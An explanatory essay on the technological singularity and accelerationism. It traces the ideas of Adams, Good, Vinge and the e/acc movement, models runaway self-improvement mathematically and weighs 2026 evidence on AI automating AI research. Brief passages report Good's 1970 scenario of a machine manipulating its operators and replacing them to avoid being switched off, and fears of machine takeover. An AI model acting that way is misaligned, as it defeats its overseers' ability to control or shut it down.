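# The technological singularity and the case for accelerating AI: the ideas, the arguments and their influence

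## What the singularity and accelerationism are, and how they met

The technological singularity is a supposed future point at which intelligence greater than human makes change so fast and strange that people can no longer predict or control it. In most tellings, the greater intelligence is a machine. Accelerationism is a family of views that technological or capitalist change should go faster, or that nobody can slow it and nobody should try. The singularity began as a forecast among mathematicians and science-fiction writers, while accelerationism began as a position in philosophy and politics, and some versions of it don't include a singularity. Since about 2022, the two have appeared together so often in arguments about artificial intelligence that outsiders tend to take them for one doctrine.

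Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though the term is loose. In *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of how people argue about AI's future, Fisher and Severini (2025) use it to mean AI that can match or surpass people across a range of tasks, and they admit to having nothing very precise in mind. Superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Most accounts of a singularity require superintelligence and treat AGI as the step before it. A singularitarian is someone who believes that a singularity is coming and acts to bring it about or to make it go well.

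### A short chronology

- 1904 and 1909: The American historian Henry Adams proposes a "law of acceleration" for human history and tries to calculate where it ends.
- 1958: The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam publishes an obituary of his friend John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing, and recalls a conversation about an approaching "singularity".
- 1965: The British mathematician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, describes an "intelligence explosion", a runaway in which machines design better machines.
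- 1983 and 1993: Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, brings the singularity to the readers of *Omni* magazine. Ten years later, in a paper for a NASA symposium, he says he will be surprised if it comes before 2005 or after 2030.
- 1990s: The British philosopher Nick Land writes of technology and markets as one self-driving process, technocapital, on its way to a singularity.
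- 1999 to 2024: The inventor Ray Kurzweil carries the idea to a mass readership in a run of books from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* to *The Singularity Is Nearer*. From 2005 he gives the date as 2045.
- 2013: Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek publish an accelerationist manifesto of the left, which calls for keeping the technology that capitalism has produced and getting rid of capitalism.
- 2022: In May a Twitter user called Beff Jezos, whom *Forbes* later identified as Guillaume Verdon, announces effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which calls for the fastest possible growth of technology.
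- 2023: On 16 October the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen publishes "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Six weeks later Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, publishes "My techno-optimism", in which he proposes to speed up protective technologies first. His name for this is defensive accelerationism, or d/acc.

### Three things called "the singularity"

Fisher and Severini cite a count of at least nine theories of the singularity, many of them overlapping. Most of the confusion comes from treating three separate claims as one: that change is accelerating, that machine intelligence will undergo runaway growth, and that the future can't be predicted beyond a certain point.

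The claim about accelerating change is the oldest, and it does not require a thinking machine. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, Adams used coal to measure progress. He estimated that the power people got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, and he checked this rate against the power of ocean steamers. A traveller in 1905 could cross the Atlantic on a steamer with 30,000 horsepower. Halving that number every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams considered accurate enough for his purposes. He had no such figures for earlier centuries, so he assumed a rate. He thought the exact period mattered little until people had admitted that change was accelerating. He concluded that another generation of acceleration "would require a new social mind".

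Five years later Adams put dates on the idea. In "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, he supposed that the length of each phase of human thought, in years, is the square root of the length of the previous one. If the mechanical phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the electric phase would last about seventeen and a half years and end in 1917. An "ethereal" phase of about four years would then bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase ran to 2000 instead, thought would reach that limit in about 2025. After that he could imagine either a long stationary period or a transformation like that of water into vapour.

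Adams offered all this as an imaginary ideal case, and the reasoning is weak. Moving the end of the mechanical phase by a century moves the end of the whole series by a century, so the final date mostly restates an assumption. The square root of a length of time also depends on the unit. Had Adams counted in months, 300 years would have been 3,600 months, and the electric phase would have lasted 60 months, ending in 1905. (Fisher and Severini credit him with forecasting "a straight line to infinity" by 2025, but he drew that line in a separate calculation, about the force of thought in the twentieth century as a whole.) Still, he was early in fitting a curve to history and reading a date off the end of it.

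Later writers have made more of von Neumann's remark about a singularity than the record supports. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, gives it one sentence. He recalls a conversation about how the accelerating pace of technology and of changes in how people live made it look as though humanity were nearing "some essential singularity", after which its affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam did not date the conversation, quote it directly or say which speaker chose the word. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a paper written to inform policymakers, presents the remark as von Neumann's forecast and his "canonical definition" of the term. But Ulam described only how things appeared, and he did not mention intelligent machines. A page later, he added that von Neumann had been remarkably good at predicting the events of the Second World War but wrong about the calamity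 he thought extremely likely to follow it.

Runaway machine intelligence is a different claim because it names a cause. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. This mechanism, in which an AI improves the process that makes AI, is usually called recursive self-improvement. It doesn't depend on a trend going back to 1400, and it could begin in a decade when other technology was advancing slowly. The growth can also follow a different curve. A quantity that doubles every ten years, like Adams's coal-power, grows very large but has a finite value at every date. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before (ten years, then five, then two and a half), infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years, and the formula has no value at the twentieth year. Mathematicians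 call such a point a singularity, and steady exponential growth never reaches one. No real machine could follow the curve all the way up, and an intelligence explosion need not have this shape.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, stressed the difference between faster progress and greater minds. He thought von Neumann had meant only normal progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it people would get more new technology than they would ever properly absorb.

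Vinge added the claim that no one can predict what lies beyond the transition. In his January 1983 *Omni* piece, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes under *Singularity*, he called the coming transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He told *Wired* in 1995, in an interview kept in Elon University's archive of predictions, that he called it a singularity because things beyond that point are completely unknowable. At the centre of a black hole, density and curvature become infinite in the equations, which means the theory no longer describes anything. The black hole's event horizon, the boundary past which an outside observer can see nothing, fits Vinge's meaning better, and Eden uses it to explain the metaphor. Vinge had come to the idea as a novelist. He reported that writers of technically careful science fiction increasingly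 felt an opaque wall across the future, because they could not write convincingly about characters cleverer than themselves.

This last claim is about what people can know, and it does not follow from speed alone. A very fast change could be predictable in outline, like the fall of a dropped stone, and even a slow change could be hard to predict.

Many writers therefore accept one of the three and reject another. Eden looked for a common core and settled on acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, so he had to class the physicist Eric Chaisson as a critic. Chaisson accepts acceleration and expects minds beyond ours, but sees no reason to think that this step will matter more than earlier leaps in cosmic complexity. Kurzweil extends his curves smoothly past the arrival of superhuman intelligence and describes what lies there, which is hard to reconcile with Vinge's wall across the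 future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2007 that the different senses of the word contradict one another and that people should stop treating them as if they supported one another. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge allowed for both "hard" takeoffs and "soft" ones, which take years and whose beginning and end people may dispute, and he put Kurzweil on the soft side. When Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, declared in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", he also said that it was part of one exponential curve without a single tipping point. That is a claim about acceleration, and people can accept it without believing in Vinge's wall.

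Accounts of the singularity also differ on who becomes superintelligent. Vinge listed four routes: computers that become superintelligent, computer networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Eden distinguishes a singularity of artificial minds, which writers usually describe as a threat, from one of enhanced humans, which they usually describe as an escape from disease and ageing. People who expect to become superintelligent themselves have a motive for speeding up progress that people who expect to be replaced lack.

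### The several uses of "accelerationism"

*Silicon Valley-isms*, a glossary from the University of Southern California, defines accelerationism as the view that technology and markets should move faster, to transform society radically or break with the existing order. It associates the term with Land, Andreessen and the investor Peter Thiel, and with extreme deregulation, self-governing "startup cities" and rule by engineers in place of democracy. The general definition applies widely, but those policies don't. Williams and Srnicek wanted no such cities, and Buterin's d/acc is largely an argument about which technologies should be accelerated. White supremacists also use the word, for a strategy of terrorist violence meant to hasten the collapse of society, but they don't share the ideas about the singularity held by the accelerationists described here.

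Even among those who write about technology, "accelerationism" covers two claims. One is a recommendation that people speed change up, which assumes that somebody has a choice. The other is a prediction that change will go on whatever anyone does. Accelerationists often assert both, though the prediction is hard to reconcile with the assumption that somebody has a choice.

Land had joined acceleration to a singularity in the 1990s, for a small academic readership, but the link that mattered for AI was made later, by different people. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Verdon admitted that his announcement of e/acc was partly a joke, yet within a couple of years the movement had attracted Andreessen, Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, and other well-known technologists, some of whom added "e/acc" to their online names. The movement's programme was less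 clear than its enemies, chiefly AI safety, the field that studies the risks of advanced AI, and effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good with one's money and time, whose name e/acc parodies.

Those enemies included some of the most committed believers in a singularity. Yudkowsky's institute was originally called the Singularity Institute. He and Verdon could agree that machines far beyond human ability were possible and perhaps near, yet draw opposite conclusions. Believing in a singularity therefore doesn't make someone an accelerationist, and the left's 2013 manifesto shows that accelerationists need not believe in one.

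The older texts are split in the same way. Good began his paper by saying that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Vinge thought that if the singularity was possible, competition between states and firms made it unstoppable, but he admitted that he would sometimes be more comfortable viewing it from a thousand years away than from twenty. Adams recommended neither hurry nor delay. He wrote that resistance to a superior mass was "futile and fatal" and that a teacher could only teach the mind to react.

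The same forecast can therefore support haste, dread or resignation. It becomes a reason to hurry only when combined with another belief, such as that every year of delay means more deaths, that a rival will get there first, or that the process is good in itself. Singularity thinking and accelerationism together raise two questions. The first is how those added beliefs work and whether they hold up, and the second is whether any of this thinking has influenced people in power. Fisher and Severini think that belief in a transformative AGI is self-fulfilling, because anyone convinced that the technology will come and remake society has a strong incentive to own it first, and so helps to bring it about. The USC glossary describes the White House's enthusiasm for rapid AI development as an echo of accelerationist thinking. But that resemblance doesn't establish influence, because there are other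 reasons to build quickly. A laboratory whose founders expect a singularity will build as fast as it can, but so will one that only wants to beat its competitors to market, and so will a government that knows nothing of Vinge and is worried about China.

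## Good's intelligence explosion and the evidence for it in 2026

Good's argument of 1965 takes only a few lines, and most later writing about runaway machine intelligence rests on it. He called a machine that far surpasses people at all intellectual work "ultraintelligent". Since it would also be better at designing machines, he concluded, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. With the steps that Good left unstated written in, the argument has four premises:

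1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at designing machines.
3. Somebody sets the machine to design its successor, and can build what it designs.
4. Each successor improves on the last by enough, and soon enough, for progress to speed up instead of petering out.

The weakest part of Good's argument is his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His definition implies the premise about surpassing people at design, but not the premise about successors. A machine could be a better engineer than any human even if each improvement were harder to make than the last, and the result would then be a long run of shrinking gains.

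Good used an argument about cost to defend his claim that people could build such a machine. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat quotes his reply to the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomic, but he thought it fairly probable that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence. That figure looks like a guess. His guess about the design has held up better. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks.

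### Survival, docility and Good's change of mind

Good opens his paper by saying that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, but people who quote his famous paragraph seldom mention that sentence. They also tend to leave out the condition at the end of the paragraph's last sentence. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat noticed both omissions. The organism.earth page *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* still ends the sentence at "need ever make".

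The omitted opening sentence turns a forecast into a reason to hurry, and the omitted proviso makes the benefit depend on controlling the machine. The proviso is also odd because Good expected the machine itself to explain how to control it, so people would have to trust its advice before they knew how to keep it in check.

Barrat traces the hope to Good's wartime work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, on early computers that helped to defeat Germany. In Barrat's reading, Good came to believe that only better minds could deal with the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, and that machines would have to provide those minds.

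Good also saw the danger early. lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes a 1959 text in which Good already described the "explosion" and thought it could end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He wrote that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. (Von Neumann had come close to the idea of an explosion ten years earlier, when he argued that automata above a critical level of complexity could build others more complex than themselves.) In 1970 Good dismissed the plan of simply switching off a dangerous machine, because the machine could recommend its own operators, suggest that they get good pay, and later replace them with robots. He wanted an association to study the matter and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

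In the 1965 paper, Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award, and he submitted a short third-person autobiography. It was not read out at the ceremony, but Barrat got a copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for thirty years. In it, Good suspected that "extinction" should now replace "survival" in the 1965 paper's opening sentence. He thought international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by machines, and he compared humanity to lemmings.

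Barrat calls this a U-turn, which slightly overstates the change. Good had named extermination as a possible outcome almost forty years earlier, and the biography's remark that man would probably construct the "deus ex machina in his own image" repeats the abstract of the 1965 paper. He does seem to have given up hope that anyone would stay in control.

### The mathematics of runaway growth

Whether progress speeds up or peters out depends on how strongly capability feeds back on its own growth. Let A stand for the capability of AI, and suppose that

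dA/dt = A^k

The left side is the speed at which capability grows, and the exponent k sets the strength of the feedback. If k is 1, doubling the capability doubles the speed. If k is 0.5, doubling the capability raises the speed by only 41%, and if k is 1.5, it nearly triples it. Starting from A = 1, the three cases develop as follows:

| Time | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
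| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

Growth is exponential when k = 1 and slower than exponential when k is below 1, though it need not stop. For k = 1.5, dividing both sides by A^1.5 and integrating gives t = 2 − 2/√A. As A grows without limit, the last term approaches zero and t approaches 2, so capability passes every finite level before t = 2. The same happens for any k above 1, with the limit at t = 1/(k − 1). For k = 1.1, that is t = 10.

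Yudkowsky popularised a series that gives the same result, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes two years, the total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which approaches but never exceeds four years. This corresponds to k = 2, with a suitable unit of time. Ten doublings would multiply capability by about a thousand. The tenth would take less than a day and a half, and the twentieth would take two minutes.

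Nobody can train a large neural network or build a chip in two minutes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) generalises this point. It defines the generation time as the time one trip around the feedback loop takes, and shows that capability can't become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. If each generation takes at least a month, there can be at most twelve in a year, and twelve finite improvements, however large, produce a finite improvement.

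That still leaves room for very fast growth, because capability can outgrow every exponential and still be finite at every date. If dA/dt equals A multiplied by its own logarithm, for instance, capability grows as the exponential of an exponential. People who use these models generally expect some limit to bend the curve into an S-shape. The important question is whether capability doubles or grows a millionfold before that happens.

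### Whether ideas get harder to find

In most industries, k is below 1 as long as the number of researchers stays the same. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the effect in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020). The density of computer chips was still doubling about every two years, in line with Moore's law, but each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated that the United States as a whole had to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same rate. Economists who study AI take this as their starting point. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that Good's explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find.

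But AI has a peculiarity that farming and chipmaking lack, which is that its product can do the research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sets out the reasoning with an equation that Jones proposed in 1995. Leaving out a constant, it is

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. With L fixed, the exponent on A is below 1 and growth slows. If A instead measures the efficiency of AI software, and AI systems do the research, then more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. The two powers of A combine, and k becomes 1 + λ − β.

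An explosion then requires only that λ exceed β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, k is 1.2 and growth keeps accelerating. If β is 0.9, k is 0.8 and growth slows. Bloom's finding therefore doesn't refute Good, because ideas can get harder to find while the supply of machine researchers grows faster than the difficulty. Strictly, this model describes an explosion in the amount of machine labour, since A measures how efficiently the software runs and not how clever it is.

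Returns could also diminish more steeply than that. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) compares machine design with chess, where additional computing power yields less and less. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it rises barely faster than a straight line. According to the post, such diminishing returns are very plausible in machine design, though no one can be sure, and the burden of proof is on those who predict an explosion. Yudkowsky, who does predict one, also identifies the returns on reinvested intelligence as the key issue, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The two sides disagree about how large those returns are, and neither has measured them.

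### Experiments, chips and people

Good treated machine design as purely intellectual work, but AI researchers spend much of their effort on experiments, which need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of models. A million automated researchers sharing today's supply of chips would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments, unless they could make up for missing experiments by thinking harder. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far thought can replace computing power in AI research, but their results were inconclusive.

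Better algorithms may need more chips before they help. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress has mostly helped models trained at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this dependence with an extreme model in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the lower of algorithmic quality and training compute. If training compute stays at 100 units, capability can't exceed 10,000, however good the algorithms become.

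A process can also speed up and then stall because AI improves only one part of it. Suppose that training a model takes two steps of equal length, and that AI makes one of them almost instant. The overall speed nearly doubles, but further improvement to that step achieves almost nothing. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and it also applies to work done by people. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report by the maker of the Claude models, AI now produces so much code at the company that human review has become a bottleneck. If people kept doing a tenth of the work at their old speed, progress could be at most ten times faster, even if machines did the rest instantly.

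Better AI can reduce these obstacles, because it earns money that buys more chips and may help to design them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) therefore treats the classic story's software loop as one of several that could feed back into AI progress. But loops that depend on factories and investors are slower than the software loop, and other people can interrupt them. Local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count by *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

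### One kind of intelligence or several

A in these equations is a single quantity. Good's definition also treats capability as one thing, since a machine that surpasses people at *all* intellectual activities can't be good only at designing machines. Real systems are better at some tasks than others, so Cunningham and colleagues separate the "narrow" capability that helps to improve algorithms from the "broad" capability that matters to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow kind has to feed back on itself for AI research to accelerate.

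This makes an explosion easier to start but less momentous. It doesn't require Good's ultraintelligent machine, because a system that was hopeless at law, medicine and conversation could start one if it were good enough at AI research. But the explosion wouldn't necessarily leave human intelligence far behind. Machines might improve quickly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and slowly where success is hard to verify. The counter-argument is that an advanced narrow system might discover, say, an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would quickly improve all other capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues consider an acceleration in narrow capabilities more likely in the near term than a broad one.

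### How long a task AI can finish

Fast progress is not by itself evidence of an intelligence explosion, because it can come from more money, chips and staff. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a test based on a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic. It is the number of further improvements of the same size that one improvement leads to by producing better AI researchers. The process amplifies itself if this number is above one and dies away if it is below one. In the paper's basic model, a laboratory can become more productive and move faster without changing the number.

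The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. It measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the longest task that a model can complete half the time. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in his newsletter *Automating AI Research* (2026), lists about 30 seconds for a leading model in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, about 6 hours in 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026. Anthropic puts the doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven. METR then reported "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which was close to the longest that METR's tasks could measure.

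A fall in the doubling time from seven months to four is a real acceleration, but it is only one fall, and the halving series requires the doubling time to keep shrinking. The measure also has limits as a stand-in for A. A model that fails half the time is a poor substitute for a colleague, and the tasks come largely from software, where AI is strongest. Above all, the inputs were growing too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models has risen four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The trend therefore doesn't show what AI would contribute if the supply of chips stopped growing.

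Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, examined the jump to Mythos Preview and concluded that it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun. The jump was one data point, and it could have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that the company might not be able to repeat.

### AI at work on AI research

Evidence from inside the laboratories bears more directly on Good's argument, but most of it comes from companies that sell the models. Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. It also reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless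 of quality.

In March 2026 Anthropic also asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, and there is good reason to distrust such estimates. Technical workers in METR's wider survey reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. Joel Becker and colleagues measured the effect of early-2025 tools on experienced programmers and found that AI made them less productive.

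Controlled tests give a clearer picture of what AI can do, though only on narrow tasks. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sped the code up by an average of about 3 times. In April 2026, Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so this result doesn't mean real training would become 52 times faster. Still, it shows that the models passed human researchers at this kind of work in less than a year.

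In another trial, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude-based agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score ran from 0%, for matching the weak model's own performance, to 100%, for matching the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

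Research may still need people to choose what to do next, and the evidence that models can do this well is weaker than the headline figure of 64% suggests. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions and had a separate Claude model judge whether an AI or the human researcher had proposed the better next step. The judge preferred Mythos Preview's proposal 64% of the time, against 51% for the best model of November 2025. Cunningham and colleagues count this among the best evidence for acceleration. But Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher went wrong. On a second set of 127 moments, where the researcher had made a strong move, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests that the models' judgement is improving, but it doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's staff.

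### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether all this amounts to a self-sustaining loop. They multiplied three quantities: how much algorithms improve when research effort rises, how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. If the product is above 1, AI progress accelerates even if the number of people and chips stays constant.

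Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the paper sets the return to research at 1. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimates the index's response to better algorithms at 6.5. The loop then sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

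Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive over that range, each point corresponded to a productivity gain of about 9%, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. That is below the threshold, even though the fourfold figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

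This result is easy to overturn. The same paper cites an estimate by Anson Ho that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that replaces the threefold figure and nothing else changes, the threshold drops to about 7%, and the loop passes the test. The 9% is also an average. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each of those points would have been worth about 19%. Other corrections would make the loop less likely to pass. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold, and a fourfold gain on the tasks that people do is a smaller gain in research as a whole, because experiments also need chips.

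In a research note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors described the calibration as very loose and a first draft. They found many possible reasons for an acceleration to fizzle out but did not think the evidence for any of them was overwhelming, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Forecasters surveyed by METR in August 2025 considered a similar acceleration possible but unlikely. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (a person with a proven record of accurate forecasts) gave an 8% chance.

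The companies hold much of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figure for the share of research spending that any laboratory devotes to running AI systems as researchers, which is one of the most important inputs to their calculation. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. But without a known starting share, that could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

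## Vinge's singularity and the claim that competition makes it unstoppable

Under Good's argument, people can prevent an intelligence explosion by not building the first ultraintelligent machine, or by not setting it to design a successor. Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that people don't really have this choice, because competition will drive somebody to take each step even if the law forbids it. Fisher and Severini trace the basic pattern of later arguments for a transformative AI to Vinge's paper.

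### The wall across the future

Vinge first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, according to a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. He thought that if people ever produced an intelligence equal to their own, things would soon be very different, and in some sense unknowable, because the creative impulse would no longer come from people.

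Vinge's *Omni* piece of January 1983 ran to about 900 words and drew part of its evidence from science fiction. He wrote that a writer who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. Fisher and Severini point out that Vinge was surer that the singularity would happen than of what would cause it. He said the process that would bring it about "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important".

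Three years later, Vinge found another way around the problem in his novel *Marooned in Realtime*, which Stephens (2015) discusses in *The Technological Singularity*. A handful of people wake from suspended animation after fifty million years and find humanity gone. One of them calls the disappearance "a Singularity, a place where extrapolation breaks down". The characters never learn what became of everyone else.

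Vinge explained the reasoning behind the wall in his 1993 paper. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because each variation has to be tested in the real world. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines able to run such simulations much faster still would leave people as far behind as people had left the animals.

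Vinge didn't think speed alone would make the future unimaginable. He used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind running very fast, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. He was more interested in minds that differed from ours as ours differ from a dog's, and complained that most speculation about superintelligence pictured only the fast kind.

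People might be able to predict a few things about superhuman minds without understanding them. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated Vinge's ideas on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped technology would let them outgrow human limits. Hal Finney took up the common comparison between people facing a superintelligence and insects facing people. A butterfly has no idea what a human is thinking, but it avoids large animals, and this crude model of the world works because some of them do try to catch it. Finney's argument is a fair objection to the claim that nothing can be known about superhuman minds, but it leaves most of Vinge's difficulty unresolved, because a novelist needs to know much more about a character than whether to avoid it.

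### A forecast built on hardware

Three of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence, all but the biological one, depended largely on better computer hardware. Hardware had improved at a steady rate for decades, and he based his forecast largely on that trend. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within thirty years, so Vinge gave fixed dates, 2005 to 2030, that could be proved wrong. The singularity did not happen before 2005, and four years remain until 2030.

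Nobody knew how much hardware a mind required. Vinge reported on a 1992 workshop at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, where a minority estimated that the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Most participants expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons did far more computing than people generally believed. If so, the computers might be short by a factor of as much as ten billion.

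Vinge also described what would happen if the pessimists were right and the singularity never came. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of design. People would have very powerful machines that would never "wake up", and the period would look like a golden age but also be the end of progress. Individual processors did stop getting much faster around then, but mainly because of heat, and chipmakers kept total computing power growing by running many processors side by side.

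Vinge took seriously the possibility that the singularity would not happen. When he ranked the outcomes in September 1998, he put a very abrupt takeoff from a mass of small networked devices first. His second was that there would be no singularity because people would never learn to manage the complexity of software. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

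In the same 1998 debate, the economist Robin Hanson pressed Vinge to explain why he expected change to be so fast. Hanson argued that history doesn't fit the idea that progress depends on the speed of the processors doing the thinking. Progress had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become enormously faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of economic growth. In reply, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued, and that progress after it would be harder to understand than earlier progress. Hanson gave up, complaining that Vinge had dramatic opinions about timing and speed but would not elaborate on or defend them.

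### "Someone else will get them first"

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He thought progress towards it would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage so compelling that laws or customs against such advances merely ensure that "someone else will get them first".

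Vinge gave this argument one paragraph and left several of its assumptions unstated. It assumes that the advantage is large enough to tempt people who know the danger, and that more than one rival can gain it, since a ban that bound the only capable builder would stop development. It also assumes that rivals can break a ban without being caught in time, and that nobody is willing to go without the advantage.

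A simple game shows how these conditions work together. Two rivals, which may be companies or states, each decide whether to build a dangerous technology. The table gives one side's scores, where higher is better, and the other side's scores mirror them.

| | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 3 | 0 |
| Build | 4 | 1 |

Each side scores higher by building, whatever its rival does. Both therefore build and score 1, although both would have scored 3 if neither had built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is roughly the situation Vinge described.

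But Vinge also thought that a superhumanly intelligent machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. If he was right, the winner of the race gains much less than it hoped for, and the argument from competition weakens as the technology becomes more dangerous to its maker. For example, if building alone is worth 2 instead of 4 because the builder loses control of what it has built, each side does better by abstaining as long as its rival abstains too. A ban can then hold if each side has good reason to trust the other.

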